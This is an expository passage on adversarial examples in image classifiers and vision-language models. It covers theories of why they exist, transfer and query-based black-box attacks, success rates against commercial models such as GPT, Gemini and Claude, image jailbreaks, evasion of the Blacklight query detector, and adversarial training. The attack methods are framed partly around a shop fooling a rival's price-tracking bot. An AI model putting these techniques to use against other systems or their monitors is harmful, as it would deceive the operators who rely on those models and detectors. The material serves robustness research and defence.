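The journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper. *A Discussion of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features"* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently reproduced the mislabelled-image experiment.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) identifies a weakness in the version with random labels. Visible features start out unrelated to a random label, so even a slight push towards the target category creates a useful correlation. Goh trained a linear classifier on the altered images using only ten robust features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on normal photographs. Trained on the next-category images, where visible features point to the wrong label, the same kind of classifier scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The random-label result therefore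 overstates what non-robust features can do, but the next-category result does not.

Another commenter, Eric Wallace, showed that networks can learn from other kinds of wrong labels. A new network trained only on an older network's mistakes, or on its answers to unrelated images, learned to classify normal test images. The original team replied that this is the same process. If the older network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label some green pictures "frog", and the new network will learn the association from them.

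Nakkiran made adversarial examples that contain no useful features. At each step, he changed the image to push one network towards the target label while keeping ten similar networks on the correct label. With a budget of 8/255, these examples fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. For ordinary PGD examples, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. A new network trained on his examples classified only 2.5% of normal images correctly, compared with 23.7% for one trained on the PGD examples.

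There are at least two kinds of adversarial example, and ordinary PGD tends to find the kind that changes useful features. The other kind comes from flaws in a particular network. In Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*, the original team agreed that this kind exists too, and denied having blamed the dataset alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these examples "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights.

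### How much of image space a network calls "cat"

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at every image that a network accepts as a cat, including images that no camera would produce. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the category *c*:

{*x* with every value between 0 and 1, such that *p*(*c* | *x*) > 0.9}

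Here *p*(*c* | *x*) is the probability the network gives to *c*. To draw each sample, they start with a new image of random noise and follow the gradient that raises this probability, clipping any value outside the range from 0 to 1. They stop when the probability passes 0.9. The search has no perturbation budget.

They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances of the samples, *λ*ⱼ, along their principal directions:

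*d* = (Σ *λ*ⱼ)² / Σ *λ*ⱼ²

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 3. If the variance in one of the three falls to 1% of the variance in each of the other two, the ratio drops to about 2.

The two-nearest-neighbours method estimates the dimension *d* of a set of samples by comparing each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour, *r*₁, with its distance to the second nearest, *r*₂. The probability that *r*₂/*r*₁ is no more than *μ* is 1 − *μ*⁻ᵈ, so the median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.0014 in 500. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with *d*, so for networks the method gives only a lower bound on *d*.

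The table compares networks that have no special protection with photographs of the same kinds of things.

| Network and image size | Participation ratio: network / photographs | Two nearest neighbours: network / photographs |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet on CIFAR-10 (3,072 numbers) | about 3,060 / 10 | at least 500 / 20 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet (150,528 numbers) | over 130,000 / 20 | not measured |
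| CLIP (150,528 numbers) | over 135,000 / 20 | at least 3,450 / 45 |

CLIP scores how well an image matches a text, so the researchers replaced the 90% threshold with a similarity of 0.6, about twice what a real photograph usually gets. The samples looked like noise. A meaningless string of letters produced a manifold with about as many dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom" did.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region extending in almost every direction must pass close to almost every image, so a picture of a dog is never far from something the network calls a cat. They illustrate this with a *d*-dimensional ellipsoid, a stretched ball, placed at random among images of *D* numbers. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

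(*D* − *d*)/6 + max(0, √(*d*/6) − *R*)²

*R* is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. With *D* = 3,072, this term is about 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. The second term matters only if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the point in the remaining directions. In the team's simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as *d* rose to its maximum.

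In this toy model, adding dimensions brings the region closer, but that doesn't explain why real adversarial examples are as close as they are. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean change of at most 1.7.

The team then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, from unprotected ones to some of the most robust available. Networks with higher robust accuracy had manifolds with fewer dimensions, and the searches had to move further from the starting noise to reach them. The most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, far above the 10 for photographs. People could recognise samples from a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional categories. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, those categories were horses, dogs and deer, with ratios between 80 and 140.

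This comparison shows a correlation. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the dimension, so training against attacks may have changed the dimension and the robustness separately. The sampling method may also produce part of the pattern. The starting noise varies in all 3,072 directions, and a small change is enough to make a fragile network 90% confident. The resulting samples are still almost pure noise, so their measured dimension will be close to 3,072. The high figure could therefore be a result of fragility instead of its cause. Robustness also doesn't always require a large drop in dimension, since a network with 43% robust accuracy still had a ratio of 3,016 for "frog". Training networks specifically for lower dimension and then attacking them would be a stronger test.

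The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figures for photographs describe pictures that exist, while those for networks include artificial images. People can also recognise a cat in a drawing or a noisy picture, so the set of images they would accept as cats is larger than the set of cat photographs.

### A theorem about untrained networks

Convolutional networks, the standard design for images for most of the 2010s, apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that such networks usually have adversarial examples even before training, when their weights are random. For any fixed input with values between -1 and 1, a single gradient step of bounded length has at least a 95% chance of flipping the network's answer.

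The length of the change needed to flip the answer doesn't grow with the number of inputs, *N*, whereas the Euclidean norm of a typical image grows with √*N*. Relative to the image, the change therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, which is essentially the smallest possible order of magnitude.

The proof rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability. The output is no larger than some constant *a*, and its sign decides the answer. The gradient at the input has a length of at least *C*. Within a distance of 2*a*/*C*, the gradient changes by no more than *C*/3, so its length stays at or above 2*C*/3. An attacker who follows it over that distance lowers a positive output by at least

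(2*a*/*C*) × (2*C*/3) = 4*a*/3

This is more than *a*, so the output changes sign. The same argument works in reverse for a negative output. A more technical argument shows that a single straight step is also enough.

The theorem assumes random Gaussian weights, two categories, a fixed number of layers and a large enough input. No layer can be much wider than the one before it, and the activation function, the nonlinear part of each layer, must be smooth. The smoothness requirement excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar result for it.

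The third fact in the proof is a form of local linearity, so the mechanism proposed by Goodfellow and colleagues is enough to produce adversarial examples in this setting. The proof involves no training data, so neither overfitting nor learned features are necessary for them. But the theorem doesn't show that every trained network must be fragile, because an untrained network hasn't learned to answer correctly and training changes its weights.

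### More features than dimensions

Another explanation involves how networks store what they learn. Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, and researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 500 numbers has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other, but it can store many more features if their directions are not all at right angles, which researchers call superposition.

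Three features in a two-dimensional layer, for example, can point 120 degrees apart. Activating one of them by 1 then shifts the reading of each of the others by −0.5. In general, the reading of feature *j* is

*a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ(*v*ⱼ · *v*ᵢ), summed over all other features *i*

Here *a*ᵢ is how strongly feature *i* is active, and *v*ᵢ is its direction, with length 1. Few features are active in a normal image, so the sum stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many features whose effects on *j* all have the same sign.

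In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition, storing more features than a network has dimensions, makes networks easier to attack. They used small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When they made each feature rarer in the training data, the networks stored more features and generally became easier to attack. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when the features settled into opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. Training the networks to resist attacks also reduced superposition.

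Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition directly in a full-sized image network. Gorton and Lewis therefore used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a layer's activity into separate features, to compare versions of ResNet18 with different levels of robustness. The autoencoder reconstructed the activity of the more robust versions more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition. PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many features in the network's last stage as clean images did. Both results fit the explanation, but neither shows that superposition caused the mistakes.

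*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) provides the clearest causal evidence. The researchers trained small networks with a narrow layer to pick the category with the most evidence in the input. They counted only changes that left the true category the same, which they could compute. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were categories, 1,000 attempts at each maximum change size tested produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions than categories, attacks succeeded, and accuracy under attack fell as more categories had to share the layer.

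The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer from one network to another. When the categories were unrelated in the training data, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% did.

Stevinson and colleagues also inserted a narrow layer into vision transformers, a newer design of image network. On CIFAR-10, they compared the overlap between categories with the perturbation's side effects, such as a push towards "ship" when the attacker wanted "car". The correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. So overlap helps to predict what a perturbation looks like, but these results don't establish that overlap makes the perturbation possible.

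The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the formula for the best attack does not alone show that superposition is the source. In the small linear networks, that formula is the gradient, so PGD should match it with or without overlap. The experiments that removed the overlap are better evidence. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

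### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations can be true together because they concern different stages of the same process. A network learns faint patterns because they help it predict the category, and it may store them in overlapping directions. Because the network responds almost linearly, an attacker can then add up small effects, and a larger image offers more of them. The perceptual manifold explanation describes the result. If a small change can turn almost any picture into a "cat", then almost every picture must be close to some image that the network calls a cat.

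Salvatore and colleagues think their findings conflict with those of Ilyas and colleagues, because robust networks shrink the whole manifold instead of just ignoring particular features. But the two findings may be compatible. A network that ignores faint patterns will classify an image as a cat only if it contains large, visible ones, which probably confines its manifold to fewer dimensions.

The explanations conflict only if someone treats one as the sole cause. Overfitting alone can't explain how a network learned to recognise deer from altered pictures of cats. Robust training partly works on standard image sets, so geometry doesn't make robustness impossible there. Untrained networks are fragile too, so the dataset can't be the only source.

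Why a perturbation works matters most to an attacker who can't inspect the target model. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one network fails against another, as Nakkiran's examples did. A shop that computes a perturbation on its own model therefore needs one that changes patterns the rival's model has also learned.

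## Fooling a model that cannot be inspected

A shop that wants to confuse a rival's price-tracking bot can't compute the gradient of a model it can't inspect. It can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that it also fools the bot's model. Or, if it can see the model's answers, it can send many slightly different images and learn from the answers which changes help.

### Building a surrogate from the model's answers

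Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, combined these approaches by training a surrogate on the target's own answers. Their target was a digit classifier at MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks automatically. They had uploaded the MNIST training images themselves, but MetaMind kept the network's design and weights secret and returned only a label for each image. Their method has four steps:

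1. Collect a few suitable images. In one version, the researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad.
2. Get the target's label for each image, and train a surrogate on these labels.
3. From each image *x*, make a new one, *x* + *λ* · sign(∇ₓ*F*ᵧ(*x*)). *F*ᵧ is the surrogate's score for the label *y* that the target gave, and *λ* is the step size, here 0.1.
4. Add the new images to the collection, which doubles it, and return to step 2.

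The new images lie in directions where the surrogate's score changes quickly, so the labels the target gives them help locate the target's decision boundary. Images of random noise didn't work, probably because they look nothing like digits.

After six rounds, the 100 drawings had become 6,400 images. The surrogate classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for MetaMind's network. Even so, perturbations computed on it with the fast gradient sign method made MetaMind's network misclassify 78.7% of the altered digits. Starting from 150 MNIST digits instead of drawings raised this to 84.2%. A fairly inaccurate surrogate can therefore still fool the target if their decision boundaries are close. In a separate test of nine surrogate designs, between 43% and 76% of the altered digits fooled the target.

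The team also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using logistic regression, a simple linear method, as the surrogate. Amazon's classifier mislabeled 96% of the adversarial examples, and Google's mislabeled 89%. According to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), neural networks and logistic regression can both serve as surrogates for every type of classifier studied except decision trees.

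These models were easy to attack. The MetaMind attack was untargeted, and its budget of 0.3 let every pixel change by almost a third of the full range. Copying a large modern model this way would take far more data and computation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) estimates that only a handful of companies could train a surrogate for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Attackers now usually start from public models already trained on similar data.

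### Several surrogates at once

An attacker using a public surrogate can cause some mistake much more easily than a chosen one. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) altered 100 ImageNet photographs using one network and tested them on four others. Depending on the pair of networks, between 61% and 95% of the untargeted examples also fooled the second network. Targeted examples almost never produced the chosen label on another network. The untargeted changes were large, with a typical size of about 23 steps out of 255 per colour value. Changes of less than two steps fooled the original network but transferred poorly.

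The team's solution was to attack several networks together. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the objective, which in the notation used here is

minimise −log(Σ *α*ᵢ*P*ᵢ(*t* | *x*′)) + *λ* · distance(*x*′, *x*)

*P*ᵢ is the probability that surrogate *i* gives to the target label *t*, and the weights *α*ᵢ add up to 1. With four equally weighted surrogates, if one gives *t* a probability of 1 and the others give it almost 0, the first term is still about 1.4. It reaches zero only when all four give *t* a probability of 1. A large proportion of the targeted examples made this way transferred. Some also fooled Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, although the researchers didn't know its model or training data and its labels were very different from ImageNet's.

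Liu and colleagues found that different networks' decision boundaries lined up well, even though their gradients were nearly at right angles to each other. This alignment helps explain why adversarial examples can transfer. An attacker also has more than one direction to choose from. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated that adversarial examples span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant fraction of it. They also described cases in which transfer fails.

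### Random changes during the search

An attack with many small steps can overfit its surrogate, much as a network can overfit its training data. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, reduced this problem by changing the image at random during the search. At each step, with probability one half, they enlarged the image slightly and placed it at a random position within a black border before computing the gradient. This is meant to stop the perturbation from depending on details of one network, a different purpose from that of expectation over transformation.

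They also tested momentum, an earlier technique that keeps a running total of past gradients:

*g*ₖ₊₁ = *g*ₖ + ∇ₓ*L* / ‖∇ₓ*L*‖₁

The attacker follows the signs of *g* instead of those of the latest gradient, so one unusual gradient has less effect. Dividing by ‖∇ₓ*L*‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, gives every step equal weight.

The table shows how often each attack succeeded with a budget of 15/255 and Inception v3 as the surrogate. The last column is for a network trained to resist transferred attacks.

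| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Resistant network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 64.6% | 23.5% | 3.6% |
| Repeated steps | 99.9% | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Repeated, with random resizing | 99.9% | 35.5% | 2.8% |
| Repeated, with momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 4.7% |
| Repeated, with both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 7.0% |

Success on the surrogate is therefore weak evidence of success on other models. The benefit of resizing also depends on the surrogate. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that resizing can reduce transfer when the surrogate is robust.

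### Matching another picture in CLIP

A vision-language model answers in free text, so an attacker has no fixed list of labels to aim at. But most of these models contain an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers for the language model to use. Such a list is called an embedding. Companies don't publish the encoders in their commercial products, but CLIP and several others are public. An attacker can choose a target picture and look for a perturbation that moves the altered image towards it in these public encoders:

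maximise Σ cos(*f*ᵢ(*x* + *η*), *f*ᵢ(target)), such that ‖*η*‖∞ ≤ *ε*

Here *f*ᵢ is encoder *i*, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues used this objective to attack commercial systems.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added random cropping in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. At each of 300 steps, they cropped the altered image to between half and all of its area, enlarged the crop to full size and compared it with the target in three versions of CLIP. Each part of the image then had to resemble the target, not just the whole. Matching whole images produced the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on commercial models, another sign of overfitting. Using one version of CLIP instead of three reduced success by about 40%.

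The results on 100 images depended heavily on the budget and the model:

| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

The test for success was lenient. Each commercial model wrote captions for the altered image and the target, and a language model rated the captions' similarity from 0 to 1. A score above 0.3 counted as a success. With the largest budget, GPT-4o's captions contained all of the target's main keywords in only 13% of cases.

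For current models, the best evidence comes from Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They used five public encoders, three of them versions of CLIP, and changed the method in three ways:

- **Matching parts of the picture.** An encoder also produces an embedding for each small patch of the image. The attack sorts these into ten groups and matches them with similar groups in the target, giving less weight to groups that have no good match.
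- **Varying light and colour.** At each step, the attack computes gradients for copies of the image with different brightness and colour balance.
- **Adjusting the weights.** The attack changes each encoder's influence according to how its similarity to the target is changing.

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested the attack on five recent commercial models, with 1,000 pairs of images and a budget of 16/255. Success now required a similarity of at least 0.5. The attack succeeded on 81% of pairs with Gemini 3.7 Flash, 76% with Claude Opus 5, and between 56% and 61% with three versions of GPT-5.6. The average was 66.7%. On six slightly older commercial models, the attack averaged 75.0%, while the 2025 cropping attack averaged 34.8% under the same rule.

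In a smaller test of 100 pairs on the older models, the attack's success rate fell from 85.5% to 69.2% without the matching of parts and to 67.5% without the light and colour changes. JPEG compression at a typical quality setting reduced it only to 80.3%. Because this test was small and its success rate was about ten points higher than in the full test, its figures are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting success.

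Newer models are not reliably harder to fool. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that simple transfer works less well on commercial models than on open ones, so its tests on the commercial models also used several surrogates and random transformations. All of these results concern descriptions of whole pictures, and the success rates may not apply to a bot that reads one price from a page.

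### Why some attacks do not transfer

Two earlier research teams had found that image jailbreaks, pictures that make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests, did not transfer from one model to another. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain this by where the change enters the model. They start with a simple network:

*f*(*x*) = *w* · *φ*(*x*)

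The network turns the input *x* into an internal representation *φ*(*x*), a list of *H* numbers, and the weights *w* turn this list into a score. Suppose a second network uses a rotated version of this representation and has weights rotated to match. The two networks give the same score for every input, so any change to the input changes both scores by the same amount.

An attacker could instead add a change *δ* directly to the representation. The first network's score then changes by *w* · *δ*, and the second's by *w* · (*Qδ*), where *Q* is the rotation. If the rotation is random and *δ* is the best attack on the first network, the second change divided by the first averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√*H*, where *H* is the number of values in the representation. With 1,000 values, the second score typically changes by about 3% as much as the first, and half the time in the opposite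 direction.

Gupta and colleagues then trained ten copies of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. Pixel perturbations worked about as well on new copies as on the copies used to create them. Perturbations of an internal layer rarely transferred, although those at the first layer sometimes did. Attacking more copies at once made no difference, perhaps because the copies were too alike.

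Attacks on one model's internal representations can transfer to another model when the two models' representations are similar. In language models, researchers attacked the internal numbers that represent the first part of a prompt. These attacks transferred among 13 versions of one Llama model, whose representations had a cosine similarity above 0.9, but mostly failed between independently developed models, where the similarity was below 0.05.

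In many vision-language models, an adapter converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Gupta and colleagues found that different models' adapters produced very different representations of the same pictures. They argue that an image jailbreak therefore behaves like an attack on the internal representation, even though the attacker changes only pixels.

The attacks with high success rates on commercial models may not contradict this, because they aim to make a model misrecognize an image, not to jailbreak it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these attacks transfer because they target basic visual features that many encoders share. A jailbreak also has to control what the language model does with the adapter's output. If this is right, a shop has a better chance of making a bot mistake one product for another than of giving it instructions through pixel noise. The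 explanation is tentative, since real networks differ by more than a rotation and Gupta and colleagues tested only vision-language models with adapters.

### Learning from the model's answers

An attacker who can send images to the target and see the results doesn't need a surrogate. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, describe several such attacks. If the model returns scores, an attack called NES estimates the gradient by adding random noise to the image many times:

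gradient ≈ (1 / *nσ*) Σ *L*(*x* + *σu*ᵢ, *y*) · *u*ᵢ

Each *u*ᵢ is a random noise pattern, *σ* sets its strength, and *n* is the number of patterns. Patterns that raise the loss more get more weight, so the weighted sum points roughly in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The attacker takes a PGD step in that direction and repeats the process. The Square attack changes randomly placed squares of pixels by the maximum amount allowed, keeps the changes that raise the loss, and gradually moves to smaller squares, so it doesn't need to estimate a gradient.

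If the model returns only a label, small changes to an image usually leave the label the same, so the attacker learns nothing from them. The Boundary attack therefore starts with an image that the model already labels differently from the original, which may look nothing like it. The attack takes small random steps and moves towards the original, keeping only changes that leave the two labels different. The result is an image close to the original but just across the decision boundary.

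HopSkipJump is usually faster at finding a wrongly labelled image close to the original. It blends a wrongly labelled image with the original and uses binary search to find the point where the label changes. It then adds random noise around that point and records which patterns give a wrong label, which shows roughly which way the boundary between right and wrong labels faces. It uses this estimate to choose its next step, then repeats the search.

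*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues) reports that producing one adversarial example usually takes between 1,000 and 1,000,000 queries. Such attacks often succeed every time, even on large models. Attacks that are untargeted or use small images can take far fewer queries. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the Square attack needed an average of 67 queries, about 50 of which were used to identify the defence, while HopSkipJump needed 1,063.

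### Blacklight

Query attacks send long runs of nearly identical images, which a model's operator can look for. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed detecting attacks in progress by comparing each query with earlier ones from the same account, and banning the account if too many were alike. But an attacker could open another account. In an example from Li, Shan and colleagues, an attacker who did this received answers to 322 of 328 queries.

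Blacklight compares queries from all accounts. It first rounds the pixel values coarsely, so most small changes disappear. It then hashes many overlapping stretches of pixels into short codes that don't reveal the original values, and keeps 50 of the codes as the image's fingerprint. Blacklight rejects a query if about half of these codes match the fingerprint of an earlier one. Comparing codes is fast enough for a service that handles millions of images, and the operator can clear the stored fingerprints every day or two.

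Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight query attacks. It detected most of them within two to nine queries, and the Boundary attack within 50 on average. Because it rejected most later queries, none of the attacks succeeded.

Those attacks did not adapt well enough to the defence. Feng and colleagues showed that attackers who adapt to Blacklight's rejections can raise their success rate from 0% to as much as 99% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on ImageNet. They estimated that the extra queries would cost $1 to $18 on commercial services. The adapted Boundary attack did worse, succeeding only 38% of the time on ImageNet. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also reports evading Blacklight with a modified Boundary attack.

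A stricter detection threshold rejects more honest users. When Feng and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of harmless images that Blacklight rejected rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. But every adapted attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) argues that every defence of this kind must trade robustness against ordinary accuracy.

Some honest users also routinely send similar images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* gives the example of stills from a security camera. A price-tracking bot would probably cause the same problem, since it keeps returning to the same product pages. Blacklight also can't detect an attacker who prepares the image entirely on public surrogates, because the target receives only the finished image.

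### What a page owner can observe

Someone protecting a web page is usually in a worse position than any of these query attackers. The scraper decides when to visit, and its model's output goes to a rival's database, so the page owner sees the request but gets no label or score.

Watching the rival's prices for a reaction would be slow. If the bot visited one product page every hour and each visit led to a visible response, collecting 1,000 responses would take six weeks, and 1,000,000 would take 114 years. Using many product pages would speed this up, but prices also change for other reasons.

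Transfer is therefore the more realistic approach. Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers can often test an altered image through a public service or a private account before using it. Such testing helps a shop if the bot relies on a well-known commercial model and the shop guesses which one. The shop would still not know how the bot resizes the image, what prompt it gives the model, or whether it processes the image at all.

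## Defences and how far they have come

The most reliable defence so far is adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples computed against itself. Ordinary training looks for weights, *θ*, that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after an attacker has made the most damaging change that the budget allows:

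minimise over *θ* the average over (*x*, *y*) of [the maximum over ‖*η*‖∞ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *η*, *y*)]

The maximum in brackets is the fixed-budget attack, and the minimisation around it is the training. Researchers call this a min-max problem and approximate the maximum with PGD.

### Training on attacked images

The settings here for the basic procedure are those that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used to train the most robust CIFAR-10 network known (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024).

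1. Take a batch of one or two thousand labelled images.
2. Add a random perturbation to each image, within a budget of 8/255.
3. Improve each perturbation with ten steps of PGD against the network's current weights, moving each colour value by 2/255 per step.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels.
5. Repeat with the next batch, computing new perturbations because the weights have changed.

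Step 4 treats each perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut. At the true maximum, a small shift in the perturbation makes no first-order difference to the loss, so only the direct effect of the weights matters. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, and a poor approximation can move the weights in the wrong direction. A network trained only against the fast gradient sign method may learn to make that single step ineffective but remain vulnerable to PGD.

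Bartoldson and colleagues also used a refinement called TRADES, which adds a penalty to the loss on the unaltered image. The penalty grows with how far the attack shifts the network's output percentages, and its multiplier (here 5) sets the balance between ordinary and robust accuracy.

Ten steps of PGD make each round of training take about nine times as much computation. Training the best network also required far more pictures than CIFAR-10 contains, so the team used image generators to produce 300 million synthetic ones. Training this network, which sorts 32-by-32-pixel pictures into ten categories, took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

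Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, made adversarial training practical for a network with a billion weights and a collection of more than a billion web images. They did most of the training on shrunken images with a single PGD step, then finished with a short stage that used full-size images and three steps. In a trial on a smaller network, shrinking the images from 224 to 112 pixels across cut computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by about two percentage points. Their largest network still took about 12 times as much computation as the previous record holder, and they estimate that it would have taken about 250 times as much without the shortcuts.

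### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training discourages a network from using faint patterns, even though these help it classify ordinary pictures. An example based on one by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every picture has one visible feature, worth +1 or −1, that matches the category 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 faint features, each averaging 0.03 in the direction of the right category, with a standard deviation of 1.

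A classifier that adds up the faint features gets an average total of 300 with a standard deviation of 100, so it is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move every number by 0.06 changes the average to −300, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the visible feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. No training method can give the second classifier the accuracy of the first, because the extra accuracy comes from the features the attacker controls.

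Real networks show a loss of similar size. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust networks with ordinary ones of identical design. On unaltered images, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 categories. These averages include many early networks. On ImageNet, the mean accuracy of newly published robust networks on unaltered images rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, and one of them beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.4 points.

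Ilyas told Communications of the ACM that the loss of accuracy is not necessarily bad, because the lower figure may be a more realistic estimate of how well a network would do if it recognised images as people do. But a company that accepts the loss still has a product that makes more mistakes.

### How researchers measure robustness

Most researchers now use AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so nobody can make a defence look good by tuning the attack badly:

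- **Auto-PGD** is a version of PGD that shortens its steps when the loss stops rising.
- **Targeted Auto-PGD** aims at one wrong category at a time and uses a different loss.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- **Square**, the query attack described in the last section, needs no gradient.

The second attack's loss is a ratio of differences between the network's raw scores:

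(score of *t* − score of *y*) / (highest score − average of the third- and fourth-highest scores)

AutoAttack, a standard test of defences, runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if the network answers correctly after all of them. One attack is guided by a ratio of differences between the network's class scores. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged, but it can flatten the usual loss until its gradient vanishes, which is how defensive distillation stopped earlier attacks.

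Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound. As Salvatore and colleagues explain, the true robust accuracy is the share of images for which no perturbation within the budget fools the network, and nobody can try every perturbation. A better attack can only lower the figure. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% for their CIFAR-10 network with 20 steps of PGD, and the figure for their method under AutoAttack is 44.0%. Such a small drop after years of better attacks is good evidence that the robustness was real.

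RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack's four attack methods on about a hundred CIFAR-10 networks and on smaller sets of networks for other tests. Because researchers could design a defence specifically against those four methods, RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks each network by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

| Test and budget | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
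|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended WideResNet | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The network that holds the CIFAR-10 record dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. On ImageNet, Wu, Huang and colleagues have since reported a slightly higher robust accuracy of 71.5% in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025). The best ordinary networks in Bunzel's comparison reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. The leading robust CIFAR-10 network is therefore about six percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary one, and an attacker can still make it fail on a further 20% of the test images.

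### What the benchmark figures leave out

A robust accuracy figure applies only to the attack budget at which it was measured. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet against 20 steps of PGD. Accuracy fell steadily from 60.6% on unaltered images to 45.3% at a budget of 1/255, 20.6% at 3/255 and 8.2% at 5/255, with no threshold below which the network was safe.

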